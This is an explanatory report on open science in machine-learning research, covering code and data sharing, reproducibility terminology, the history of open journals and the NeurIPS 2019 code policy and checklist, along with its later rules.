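# Open science in machine-learning research: sharing code, data and models, and what it does for reporting and reproducibility

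## What does open science ask of a machine-learning paper?

Open science is a movement to make research transparent and to keep its products, such as papers, data and code, accessible over the long term. In machine learning, where programs learn tasks from examples, it has mostly meant publishing code, data and trained models along with papers. It also includes checklists on which authors declare what their papers contain, and organised attempts to repeat published experiments.

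Vicente-Saez and Martinez-Fuentes (2018) could find no formal definition of open science, although the term was already in use. In *Open Science now*, they reviewed the literature and defined it as "transparent and accessible knowledge that is shared and developed through collaborative networks". That is too broad to check a particular paper against. UNESCO's *Recommendation on Open Science* (2021) is more specific, listing publications, research data, source code, teaching materials and hardware designs as things that should be open. Much of the rest of the document concerns the public's part in research and dialogue with indigenous knowledge, which has little bearing on a paper about neural networks. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) use a narrower definition in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, a report on the 2019 reproducibility programme of NeurIPS,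 one of the field's largest conferences. For them, open science means public code, data and papers, a more transparent research process, and better reporting in papers.

Transparency and long-term accessibility are the two principles that matter most for a machine-learning paper. Transparency means that an outsider can see how the authors got their result. Long-term accessibility means that the outsider can still get the materials years later. A link to a folder on a student's university web page provides transparency at publication, but it stops working once the student graduates and the university deletes the page. UNESCO therefore asks researchers to deposit these materials in repositories that an established institution maintains for long-term preservation. It says access should be "as open as possible", but allows proportionate restrictions for reasons such as privacy, national security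 and intellectual property.

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, and journals matter less than in most sciences. Authors submit a full paper by a fixed deadline, and reviewers judge it. At NeurIPS, authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. If a paper is accepted, its authors submit a final text, called the camera-ready version. NeurIPS accepted 21.1% of its 6,743 submissions in 2019. Some conferences, such as ICLR, post all submissions publicly during review. Acceptance is a noisy signal of quality. Pineau and colleagues recount that the 2014 NeurIPS chairs sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate groups of reviewers. With a target acceptance rate of 22.5%, the groups disagreed about 57% of the papers on the accepted list.

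### What a stranger would need to repeat one experiment

In a hypothetical paper, researchers with 20,000 photographs of moths from 50 species propose a new way to crop the photographs before training a neural network on them. They report that the network identifies the right species in 93% of test photographs with the new crops, compared with 91% with ordinary crops. They conclude that their cropping method makes image classifiers more accurate.

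A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts with random parameters. The program assigns a species to each photograph in a small batch, compares its answers with the correct labels, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It goes through the training photographs many times. The authors then measure accuracy on photographs that they kept out of training. If they kept out 2,000, the network classified 1,860 correctly with the new crops and 1,820 with the old ones. The finding rests on that difference of 40 photographs, which small changes in how somebody repeats the experiment could easily erase.

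Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, divides such an experiment into the method under test, data preparation, the settings, the workflow that connects the steps, the data, the supporting software and the hardware. For the moth paper, a stranger would need the following.

| Item | In the moth paper | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs that crop the photographs, train the network and compute the accuracy | The stranger writes new programs and guesses wherever the text is vague |
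| Data | The 20,000 photographs and their labels, in the version that the authors used | A later version with corrected labels gives a different accuracy |
| Data splits | Lists of the photographs for training, for choosing settings and for the final test | Another 2,000 test photographs may be easier or harder |
| Hyperparameters | Settings that the authors choose before training, such as the size of each shift in the parameters and the number of passes | The network may learn badly, and the gain may vanish |
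| Random seeds | The numbers that fix the random starting parameters and the order of the photographs | Each run ends at a somewhat different accuracy |
| Software versions | The operating system and every library that the code calls | The code fails to start, or a changed default alters the result |
| Hardware | The type and number of processors | The stranger cannot tell what the experiment costs, and rounding may differ |
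| Trained model | The network's final parameters | Checking the 93% means training the network again |

These gaps are common in real papers. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, selected 30 highly cited studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, excluded eight that needed data or hardware they could not access, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the others. They found an ambiguous description of the implementation 12 times and missing parameters six times. In five cases the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, in four the authors had not described how they split it, and in another four the random seeds were missing. In five cases the authors had published code for their method but not for their experiments, as if the moth researchers had released the cropping function but not the programs that trained and scored the network.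 The sample is small and the papers are old, so the counts show what goes missing but are a poor estimate of how often it does today.

Gundersen doubts that even a careful text could replace the code, since written language is imprecise and papers have page limits. He cites a team that tried to match the results of the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and found that the first paper lacked several details they needed. Publishing the code does not guarantee identical results either. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, point out that different hardware and different implementations of the same operation can round numbers differently. The same code with the same seed may therefore reach a slightly different accuracy on another machine. UNESCO also treats open code as insufficient by itself, because reuse generally requires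 open data and a specification of the environment in which the code runs.

### Complete reporting, reproducible results and true claims

The moth paper can be well documented, reproducible or correct without being either of the other two. Readers may still be tempted to infer that a well-documented paper is reproducible, or that a reproducible one is correct.

Suppose the authors publish no code but describe every item in the table. They trained the network once with each kind of crop, and the new crops did better only because of a lucky random seed. A second team writes its own program from the text, trains the network ten times with each kind of crop, and finds no difference. Using the original seed doesn't help, because the new code uses its random numbers in a different order. The second team did not reproduce the result, and the claim was wrong, even though the reporting was complete.

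Now suppose that the text omits the split and half the hyperparameters, but the authors publish code and data that work at the first attempt. Anyone who runs the code gets 93% and 91%. However, the collection contains several photographs of each moth, and the authors put photographs of the same moth in both the training and test sets. The new crops keep more of the background, so the network can recognise a wall or leaf from the training images. This is data leakage, the passing of information from the test data into training. The result is reproducible even though the paper is badly reported, but the new crops' advantage disappears on moths that nobody has photographed before.

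A cropping method may work even though nobody can show it from the paper. For example, the student who wrote the code may have left, the disk may be blank, and the paper may not give the settings. Other teams then guess the settings, get them wrong, and see no gain.

A failed attempt to repeat a study is therefore hard to interpret. Pineau and colleagues leave open whether machine learning has a reproduction problem like that of other sciences or mainly "a reporting problem", and the two would need different remedies. Fuller papers would help with the student's lost experiment but not with the lucky seed, although a reader who saw that each method was run only once might become suspicious.

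Gundersen argues that repeating an experiment strengthens belief in its result but adds no evidence for the hypothesis behind it, which only new and different experiments can support. This seems slightly too strict. If someone suspected a bug in the moth code and then saw an independent program produce the same gain, they would have reason to be more confident in the cropping method too. But Gundersen is right about leakage, because every repetition on the same split would have the same moths in both the training and test data.

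The best measurements of how closely these properties are related come from outside machine learning. SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers, tested published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that repeating the original analysis on the original data gave at least approximately the same result for 74% of 143 papers, while tests on new data succeeded for 49% of 164 papers. The two samples differ, so the gap between the percentages is only suggestive. The stronger evidence is that the various measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another across the programme. The rates may not apply to machine learning, where an experiment is mostly a program and new data may be easy to obtain.

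### Why the word "reproducible" causes trouble

Researchers disagree about what to call each kind of repetition. Pineau and colleagues classify repetitions by whether the second team uses the same data and whether it uses the same code and analysis.

| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Same code and analysis | Reproducible | Replicable |
| Different code or analysis | Robust | Generalisable |

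In these terms, running the moth paper's programs on its own photographs tests whether the work is reproducible. Writing new programs for the same photographs tests whether it is robust, and running the original programs on new photographs tests whether it is replicable. The Turing Way, an online handbook of research practice, uses the same four words. It warns that one success with new code and new data is not enough to call a finding general.

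The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) long defined "replicated" and "reproduced" the opposite way from many other fields. It awards badges to papers whose artefacts, meaning code, data and other materials beyond the text, have passed a check. Under its original rules, "Results Replicated" meant that another team had obtained the result using the original team's artefacts, and "Results Reproduced" meant that the other team had built its own. In *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, Barba (2018) found the opposite usage widespread across disciplines and thought the ACM's justification, an appeal to the vocabulary of measurement science, was tenuous. The ACM announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) that it had swapped the two definitions to match other fields, but it left the old badges unchanged. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore certifies roughly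 the same thing as a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021, and readers have to check the version number to know which definition applies.

Even specialists use these terms inconsistently. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) calls the situation "kind of a mess" and admits that some of the organisation's own "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data, which most researchers would call replication. In machine learning, "reproducibility" is used even more broadly. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that described themselves as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and found that they covered eight different subjects. The largest group, 19.8%, was about how to decide which of two models is better. Only 16.8% dealt mainly with whether another team can get the same results from the authors' code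 and data.

Gundersen takes a different approach and classifies a repetition by the materials that the second team works from:

- R1 Description: the text alone
- R2 Code: the text and the code
- R3 Data: the text and the data
- R4 Experiment: the text, the code and the data

The labels are convenient but have two problems. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) describes an older scheme with the reverse order, in which R1 meant sharing everything and R3 meant sharing only the method. R4 also requires less than its name suggests. In their own study, Gundersen and colleagues counted a paper as R4 if they could find its data and the method's code for at least one experiment, even if they had to write other parts themselves. An R4 paper can therefore lack seeds, software versions and the trained model.

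He also distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility. If the second team's network gives every test photograph the same label as the original did, the moth experiment is outcome reproducible. If some labels differ but the same comparison of accuracies still favours the new crops, it is analysis reproducible. If the team uses a different measure and reaches the same conclusion, it is interpretation reproducible. The verdict can depend heavily on which degree is used. In one part of SCORE, at least five analysts per paper reanalysed the data from 100 papers in their own ways. The Center for Open Science reports that 74% of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave the same numerical result within a narrow tolerance.

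Sharing more makes a study easier to repeat, but it also makes the repetition a weaker test. A team with only the text must build everything afresh, so if it succeeds, the conclusion does not depend on one particular program. Gundersen describes this as a trade-off in which less documentation brings more general results, and *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) repeats the point. The generality comes from what the second team changes, so the trade-off does not justify withholding code. A team that has the original code can still ignore it, or replace one part at a time to see which part matters.

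To avoid most of these difficulties, the rest of this report uses plainer terms with fixed meanings. Rerunning a study means running the authors' code on their data. A reimplementation is new code, written from the paper's description, that tests the same claim. Reproducing a result means reaching the paper's conclusions again by either route, which is close to Gundersen's usage and wider than that of Pineau and colleagues. Replication with new data tests the claim on data that the original study did not use. Reporting quality is how completely and clearly the authors state what they did, whether or not they were right. A full rerun needs R4 materials, but a reimplementation can start from the text alone if the second team can get the data elsewhere.

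## How did sharing code and data become normal in machine learning?

In the early 1990s, years before most machine-learning researchers published any code, a group of geophysicists at Stanford made it routine to rerun the computations behind their papers, mainly for their own benefit. Schwab, who worked in Jon Claerbout's laboratory there, recalls that in the mid-1980s its members usually could not repeat their own computations a few months after a project ended "without considerable agony". From 1991 they wrote papers as electronic documents that came with the programs behind the results, so that a reader could reproduce the results with a few standard commands. According to the Stanford Exploration Project's *Reproducible electronic documents*, Claerbout and his colleague Martin Karrenbach defined "reproducible research" at a geophysics meeting in 1992.

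In a 1994 talk, which Courtès quotes in a mailing-list message, Claerbout called a published paper "an advertisement of scholarship" and said that the electronic document could be the scholarship itself. The Stanford statistician David Donoho took up the idea, and in 1995 he and Jonathan Buckheit published *WaveLab and Reproducible Research* to accompany their library of signal-analysis programs. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) quotes Claerbout's recollection that some other scientists took his group for "braggarts, liars, or crazy".

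Machine-learning researchers started by sharing data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, traces the habit to the late 1980s, when the field needed better ways to compare algorithms. David Aha, then a graduate student, created the UCI Machine Learning Repository, from which anyone could download datasets. Around the same time, DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding contests in speech and face recognition. The repository and the contests helped establish the benchmark, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks down into a prediction task, a dataset with separate training and evaluation parts, a measure of success, and a leaderboard.

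Researchers probably shared data before code because a common dataset lets them compare scores even if they share nothing else. Donoho notes that some DARPA contests let entrants keep their methods secret. In those contests, other researchers could see who had won without necessarily learning the winner's methods.

### Free papers, then free software

In 2000 the field's leading journal was *Machine Learning*, which the publisher Kluwer sold by subscription. Schölkopf (2021), in *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*, credits Leslie Pack Kaelbling with the idea of a journal that anyone could read free on the web. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) began in spring 2000. On 8 October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning* announced their resignation in a letter, which Jordan (2001) sent to colleagues in *Leading ML researchers issue statement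 of support for JMLR*. They wrote that access cost $1,050 a year for an institution and $120 for an individual. They accepted that a commercial publisher had been useful when papers circulated only in print, but argued that with the internet the fees mostly kept readers out, and that authors received none of the money. JMLR charged readers nothing and let authors keep their copyright.

Holte (2001), in *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation*, defended the old journal by insisting that its articles were already accessible to everyone electronically, since a new agreement let authors send individual copies to students and colleagues. Kluwer (2001) pointed to the journal's prestige and its more than 1,300 pages a year. But the signatories had the better case, because a reader who has to ask an author for a copy must first know that the paper exists and then hope for a reply.

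This fight was about papers rather than code, but it left researchers in control of a prominent journal, JMLR, and six years later they used it to promote open-source software. In *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) complained that few researchers published their programs. Yann LeCun and two signatories of the 2001 letter were among the paper's sixteen authors. The paper cited an informal survey in which about a third of JMLR authors said that the system in their paper was unavailable. It also described a recent dispute in the journal, in which one team could not reproduce another's results and the original team blamed the operating system.

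They argued partly that work was being wasted. Reimplementing a complicated algorithm could take months, so newcomers either repeated what others had done or left strong competing methods out of their comparisons. Their argument also concerned how improvements combine. The paper lists ten refinements to kernel methods, a popular family of algorithms at the time, and says that no publication had tested more than three of them together. Several may have gained their advantage in the same way, in which case the gains would not add up, but nobody could find out without a common body of code.

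Sonnenburg and colleagues gave several reasons why researchers kept their code private. Careers depended on citations, and software earned few. One well-known method had 766 citations, while the program that implemented it had 78. Some researchers were embarrassed by their programming. Vagueness could also help a paper. An author might get a new algorithm to work by restarting a failed run with another random seed, and published code would make that easier to spot. Reviewers were used to accepting papers without code and continued to do so.

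Sonnenburg and colleagues proposed making software count as a publication. The idea came out of a 2006 workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS), where one speaker argued that resources follow academic recognition, as the speaker recalls in *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007). Authors would send JMLR their code under an open-source licence, with a description of up to four pages. Reviewers would judge the design, the documentation and how many kinds of computer the program ran on. JMLR adopted the track. It suited general toolboxes that many people could use, but it did little for the untidy scripts behind ordinary experiments, which others need to rerun the work. The case for the track also rested more on principle than on measurement, and Sonnenburg and colleagues admitted that hard evidence comparing open and proprietary software was extremely difficult to get.

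### Sharing becomes cheap

JMLR's track increased the reward for sharing, and online services made it easier. arXiv, a free server for papers, lets authors publish their work before peer review. GitHub hosts code with its change history, and a stranger can copy a whole project with one command. OpenReview hosts conference submissions and, where the conference allows it, makes the reviews public.

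Open frameworks probably did as much as any of these. A framework such as PyTorch, which Meta developed and gave away, supplies the standard parts of a neural-network program. The moth researchers from the previous section could write their experiment as a few short files that call PyTorch for those parts. Another team that knows PyTorch could read the files in an afternoon, whereas a program written from scratch might take weeks to understand.

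Papers with Code, a free website that has since closed, linked papers to repositories that implemented their methods, whether the authors or somebody else had written the code. Its leaderboards ranked published results on each benchmark, so a reader could start from the best score on a dataset and quickly find the paper and its code. This gave authors a reason to share their code out of self-interest, since other researchers are more likely to build on a method they can try immediately. However, a link didn't guarantee that the code was complete or worked.

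In 2018 researchers acted together to defend free access to papers. Springer Nature had announced a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and a statement against it went online on 28 April, according to Asian Scientist. The signatories promised not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. Price (2018), in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?*, cites a *Science* report that about 3,000 people had signed by 15 May. Thomas Dietterich, one of the editors who resigned in 2001, rallied support. The statement also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors, because it aimed to lower barriers for scientists with little money. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) quotes the journal's reply that it could "co-exist" with free outlets. The boycott is good evidence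 that researchers felt strongly about free papers, but weak evidence about code and data, because the signatories made no promises about either.

### Did openness make the field fast?

Donoho thinks sharing explains why machine learning has moved so quickly. In an essay published in 2024, he names three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing on public challenges with a fixed measure of success. He calls the result "frictionless reproducibility" when all three take almost no effort. A researcher hears of a new result, reruns it within minutes, changes something and posts a better score. Others see the new score and do the same, so good ideas spread quickly through the field.

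Donoho supports this with cases where one practice is missing. With data and code but no challenge, researchers have no common score to improve. The million-dollar Netflix contest had data and a challenge, but entrants did not generally share code, so they could not build on one another's programs. In clinical research, patients' records are often private, so outsiders cannot repeat the work even when they know the method. Donoho even suggests that other techniques could have produced similar progress if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, given the same practices and investment.

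That last condition is a large concession, because investment is the main rival explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. It estimates that algorithms improve roughly two- to sixfold a year, measured by how much less computing power the same performance requires. On those figures, algorithms matter about as much as hardware, so Donoho's community of tinkerers could still account for much of the progress.

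Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cast doubt on an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed its innovations one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most innovations saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the innovations together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Sonnenburg and colleagues had raised the same problem about kernel methods.

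Most of the remaining progress came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The team extrapolates that these changes account for 88% of the gains it could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is a long one. If it holds, the many small improvements that a leaderboard encourages contributed relatively little in total, and the large ones mainly benefited organisations that could afford enormous training runs. Still, researchers described both large changes in public papers, so openness may have helped to spread them.

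Donoho anticipated the objection. He granted that "brutal scaling" had worked but attributed this to luck, and predicted that training costs could not rise another hundredfold in the following decade. That looks doubtful because, at fivefold a year, computing power grows a hundredfold in about three years, although cost grows more slowly as chips get cheaper. One of his own examples also weakens his case. He says that CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes, followed all three practices for three decades and that its results improved gradually. The famous jump came when DeepMind entered with what he calls "overwhelming computational resources". Openness probably did speed up the field, but his examples cannot separate its effect from that of money.

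Leaderboards may also have steered researchers towards safe work. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarking concentrated AI research on ever-larger deep-learning models at the expense of problems such as explainability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes their explanation that if researchers need a record score to publish in prestigious venues, their safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly. Progress can also stall when all these practices are in place. In *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), Jessica Hullman describes a graph from a talk showing that scores for models' provable resistance to deliberately misleading inputs had barely improved on the standard datasets in seven or eight years. One graph is thin evidence, but it fits the view that progress needs good ideas as well as sharing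 and competition.

Some defenders of benchmarks concede much of this. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* observes that statisticians would lock test data away, while machine-learning researchers put it online for everyone to use repeatedly. The deep-learning revolution was built on benchmarks, though by the usual theory they should have failed. The more immediate problem is that a small gain may be noise. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites evidence that changing the random seed can change results by more than a reported improvement. Researchers in one branch of the field had run into this problem by 2017.

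### The alarm over reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, acting (usually in a simulation) and receiving a numerical reward. On the HalfCheetah benchmark, it controls a simulated two-legged runner, and a higher total reward means it runs better. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained an algorithm called TRPO on this task ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, meaning chance alone should produce such a gap about once in 600 tries. If someone had labelled the groups "new method" and "old method", the difference would have looked like a clear advance.

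There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so the experiment shows that such a gap can appear but not how often it does. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own. Some researchers had also run more trials and reported only the best.

The choice of implementation and the size of the network mattered even more. Three public implementations of TRPO, with networks of the same size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. On another task, the score of a rival algorithm, PPO, fell from 2,790 to 61 when Henderson and colleagues gave it a larger network and left the other settings alone. An author could therefore compare a new method with a weak version of an old one, perhaps without realising it, and report a large improvement. Henderson and colleagues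 could expose this only because several teams had published their code. But readers could not learn from the code which of the three scores to treat as TRPO's real performance, or how many runs an author had thrown away.

In *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, Gelman (2024) blames incentives for leading researchers to tune a method to the problem at hand and leave the tuning out of the paper. A professor may supervise many students who each want several conference papers a year, and each paper has to look like a breakthrough. Real breakthroughs don't happen often enough to fill that many papers.

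Voluntary sharing does not remove that pressure. An author who runs fifty seeds and reports them all pays for more computing and may end up with a less impressive result than a rival who runs five. Henderson and colleagues asked for significance tests and more standardised reporting, which are easier to adopt if everyone has to adopt them at once. Conferences can require this because they decide which papers to accept. Joelle Pineau, one of Henderson's co-authors, later helped run the 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility programme, which asked authors about their code, their settings and the number of runs behind each result.

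## What do conferences ask authors to share, and how did the rules begin?

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a policy on code, a checklist that all authors had to fill in, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to repeat the experiments in accepted papers. Conferences had let authors attach code for several years, mostly without pressing them to. In 2018 NeurIPS told authors only that they could upload up to 100 megabytes of extra material, such as proofs, data or source code. ICML, the second-largest machine-learning conference, also adopted an explicit policy on code in 2019. Much of the content of later rules came from the NeurIPS programme. Pineau and colleagues printed its policy and checklist in full, with figures on how authors and reviewers responded.

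### The 2019 code policy

The programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, presented the policy as an experiment. Each of its five short clauses gave authors a lot of discretion.

It applied only to papers that proposed a new or modified algorithm and reported experiments with it. It would cover the moth paper, which proposes a new way of cropping photographs. It did not cover purely theoretical papers or comparisons of existing algorithms, so Henderson and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning would probably have been exempt.

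NeurIPS expected these papers to come with code but did not penalise authors who left it out. The organisers did plan to count the accepted papers covered by the policy that came without code.

Authors could also submit a new implementation of their method instead of the code that had produced their results. This helps researchers whose original code depends on a company's internal software, but running the new version does not rerun the original study. If a bug in the moth researchers' original program had raised the accuracy to 93%, the new version might not contain the bug, and nobody could find out where the 93% came from.

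NeurIPS wanted an official implementation of the paper's contribution. For the moth paper, that could mean sharing only the cropping function, which would leave the same gap that Gundersen and colleagues found in some older studies.

NeurIPS did not require code to run if it depended on something the authors could not release, such as a private dataset, unusual hardware like a robot, or commercial software that did not contain the new algorithm. Authors had to explain what was missing and why.

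Finally, NeurIPS expected code only from accepted papers, and only by the camera-ready deadline of 27 October 2019, so reviewers often judged a paper without seeing its code. The moth researchers could have complied fully by publishing, after acceptance, a cropping function they had never used in their experiments.

The organisers had reasons for being lenient. Researchers had objected that some data and software had to stay private and that few people could afford to repeat the largest experiments. Others worried that shared code would spread its mistakes, and thought it more useful to write a new program from the paper. Pineau and colleagues agreed that code can be wrong, but replied that checking a result is much easier with the code than without it. They thought a voluntary policy was enough for the time being and did not aim for every paper to comply.

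### The checklist

NeurIPS tried out an early version of the checklist on the camera-ready papers of its 2018 conference. In 2019 authors had to complete a revised checklist when they submitted a paper, and again with the camera-ready version if NeurIPS accepted it. They were free to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item and could add a comment.

Its 17 items fall into three groups. For models and algorithms, authors stated whether the paper contained:

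- a clear description of the mathematics, algorithm or model
- an analysis of the algorithm's complexity, meaning how its needs for time, memory or data grow
- a link to downloadable code, with a list of all the software that it depends on

For theoretical claims, they stated whether the paper gave the result, its assumptions and a complete proof.

The other eleven items concern figures and tables that report experiments. Four are about data: how the authors collected it, where to download it, what they excluded or processed beforehand, and how they split it for training and testing. Two are about how the authors ran the experiments, including every hyperparameter, the range of values they considered and how they picked the best. One is about the computing infrastructure. The remaining four are about results: the exact number of runs, a definition of the measure, clearly defined error bars,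 and an average with a measure of variation.

An error bar shows how much a result might vary, for example if the researchers trained the network again with another random seed. If the moth researchers had reported 93% from a single run, an honest answer to the checklist's question about error bars would have been "no", and a reviewer would have seen the weakness immediately. Of everything on the checklist, this question most directly addresses the problems that Henderson and colleagues exposed.

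No item on the form mentions random seeds or the trained model, so an author could truthfully answer "yes" to everything and still withhold both, which an outside reader would want. The form also records only what authors say about their papers, so a "yes" for the link to the code does not mean that anybody has opened it.

### What NeurIPS counted in 2019

The share of accepted papers with code rose from less than 50% at NeurIPS 2018 to 74.4% at NeurIPS 2019. About 40% of the 2019 NeurIPS papers included code when they were first submitted. ICML's figures for 2019 were similar, at 36% on submission and 67% in the camera-ready version.

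Part of the increase from 40% to 74.4% probably comes from which papers NeurIPS accepted. The first figure covers all submissions, the second covers only the fifth or so that were accepted, and reviewers gave higher scores to submissions with code. Some authors also added code after acceptance.

Comparing 2018 with 2019 is fairer because both figures describe accepted papers, but it can't isolate the effect of the policy. Sharing was becoming more common throughout the field, and NeurIPS had no group of papers in 2019 still under the old rules. Pineau and colleagues describe a growing trend under "only soft encouragement". That description is fair, but it doesn't show how much the encouragement contributed.

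The NeurIPS figures for 2019 also rest on authors' own answers. At least one reviewer confirmed that code was there for 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it. The remaining authors may have answered wrongly, or the reviewers may have missed a link in a footnote or an appendix. If only the confirmed cases count, the share of submissions with code drops from 40% to about 29%.

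Reviewers used the code more than the organisers had expected. In 5,298 reports, reviewers said that code was available. They said they had looked at it in 2,255 of these (43%) and that it had helped with the review in 1,315 (25%). In another 3,881 reports, reviewers had no code but wished they had. The survey did not record what "looking" involved, which could be anything from opening a folder to rerunning an experiment.

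In their checklist answers, authors said they had clearly described their method in 97% of submissions and had described how they ran their experiments in 89%. The second figure is about as high as it could be, since 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical.

The answers on statistics are harder to believe. Authors said they had clearly defined the measure or statistics behind their results in 87% of submissions, but they called error bars "not applicable" in 36%. Those percentages add up to 123, so at least 23% of submissions had both answers. Theory papers could explain only a small part of this overlap. Authors who report a measured accuracy can nearly always report how much it varies, even if they need more runs to find out. Many of these authors probably should have answered "no".

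### Why higher scores for papers with code prove little

Submissions with code received higher scores from reviewers. If code and scores were unrelated, an association this strong would appear by chance less than once in a hundred million tries, but this does not show whether code caused the higher scores.

Many other explanations are possible. A team that finishes its experiments a month before the deadline has time to tidy up its code and improve the paper. A well-funded laboratory may have engineers who prepare code for release, and enough computers to run more convincing experiments. Some topics may be both popular with reviewers and easy to share code for. In most cases where code was available, the reviewer did not report looking at it, so any effect on those reviewers would have to come from knowing that the code existed.

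A conference could settle the matter by hiding the submitted code from a random half of the reviewers and comparing the two halves' scores. NeurIPS could plausibly do this, since it split its reviewers for an experiment in 2014 and has another randomised experiment on reviewing in 2026.

The same problem affects the evidence on the checklist. Only 34% of reviewers said that the answers were useful for evaluating a submission. Those who did gave higher scores, which Pineau and colleagues count as an encouraging sign, but reviewers who already like a paper may also be more generous about its checklist. Papers whose authors answered "yes" to many items also had a higher acceptance rate, but the organisers warn that the paper's topic or the reviewers' expectations might be responsible.

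Despite listing encouraging signs, they write that they "do not have concluding evidence" that the three measures affected the quality of papers. They also leave open how accurately authors filled in the form, whether authors gained anything from doing so, and how useful the submitted code would be in the long run. The programme showed that a large conference could ask for all this without driving authors away, since submissions grew by nearly 40% that year. But the field was expanding quickly, so the growth is only weak evidence that authors welcomed the rules.

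### What a usable code release contains

NeurIPS's 2019 policy gave authors little guidance on what to put in a code release. In 2020 the website Papers with Code published the ML Code Completeness Checklist, which has five items:

- a specification of the software that the code depends on
- the training code
- the evaluation code
- the trained models
- a README file, the page of instructions that visitors see first, with a table of results and the exact commands that produce them

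The moth researchers' cropping function would fail most of the five items on this list. If they met all five, anyone with the photographs could load the trained network and run one command to check the reported 93% accuracy. The evaluation code would also show which photographs the researchers tested on, or at least how they chose them.

However, the list has no separate item for data, and it tests only whether the parts are there, so a repository can contain every file on it and still crash. NeurIPS (2026) also uses the list to check that the parts are there. In its main-track handbook, it asks for training code, evaluation code and a specification of dependencies, and refers authors to the Papers with Code guide for details. It also keeps two of the 2019 excuses for code that does not run, unusual hardware and commercial software, in nearly the same words.

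### The rules in 2026

Seven years after the experiment, NeurIPS still does not require code from most papers. It now encourages authors to submit code with the paper, so that reviewers can use it, and strongly encourages them to publish it with the camera-ready version. NeurIPS has become stricter about including the checklist, and now rejects any paper without it before review (desk rejection).

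The 2026 NeurIPS paper template lists 16 questions, and authors must justify each answer in a sentence or two. About half concern matters such as ethics, licences, social impact and the treatment of human participants. The rest cover mostly the same topics as in 2019. Authors may generally answer "no" if they give a good reason, for instance that repeated runs would cost too much. Reviewers must not reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless its contribution depends on the code, as with a new open-source benchmark.

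Every paper must, however, offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". This can be code and data, detailed instructions, a downloadable model or access to a model on the authors' servers. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will judge an experimental paper unfavourably if its authors answer "no" to this requirement. The range of options suits papers about commercial language models, whose makers may never release them. It also makes the rule hard to apply, because a reviewer has to decide whether a page of instructions would be enough.

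Two of the newer questions address earlier weaknesses. In the one on statistical significance, authors may now answer "not applicable" only if their paper contains no experiments, and they must explain what their error bars measure, such as variation between random starting points or between data splits. If authors and reviewers follow this, the odd 36% from 2019 should shrink. However, the form's general instructions define "N/A" as either "not applicable" or "not available", so the answer can still be ambiguous.

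NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the experiments in the paper, for example on failed attempts that they left out. If a paper reports two runs and discloses that the project used twenty times their computing power, readers have good reason to ask what happened in the other runs.

#### Where data and code are compulsory

NeurIPS has much firmer rules for its Evaluations and Datasets track, which publishes work such as new benchmarks in the same proceedings as the main track. The track's reviewing guidelines require working code at submission when the main contribution is a reusable program, such as an evaluation toolkit. More analytical papers may leave the code out, but their authors must explain why in writing. Reviewers then consider whether they can judge the claims without the code, and a paper may fail if they cannot.

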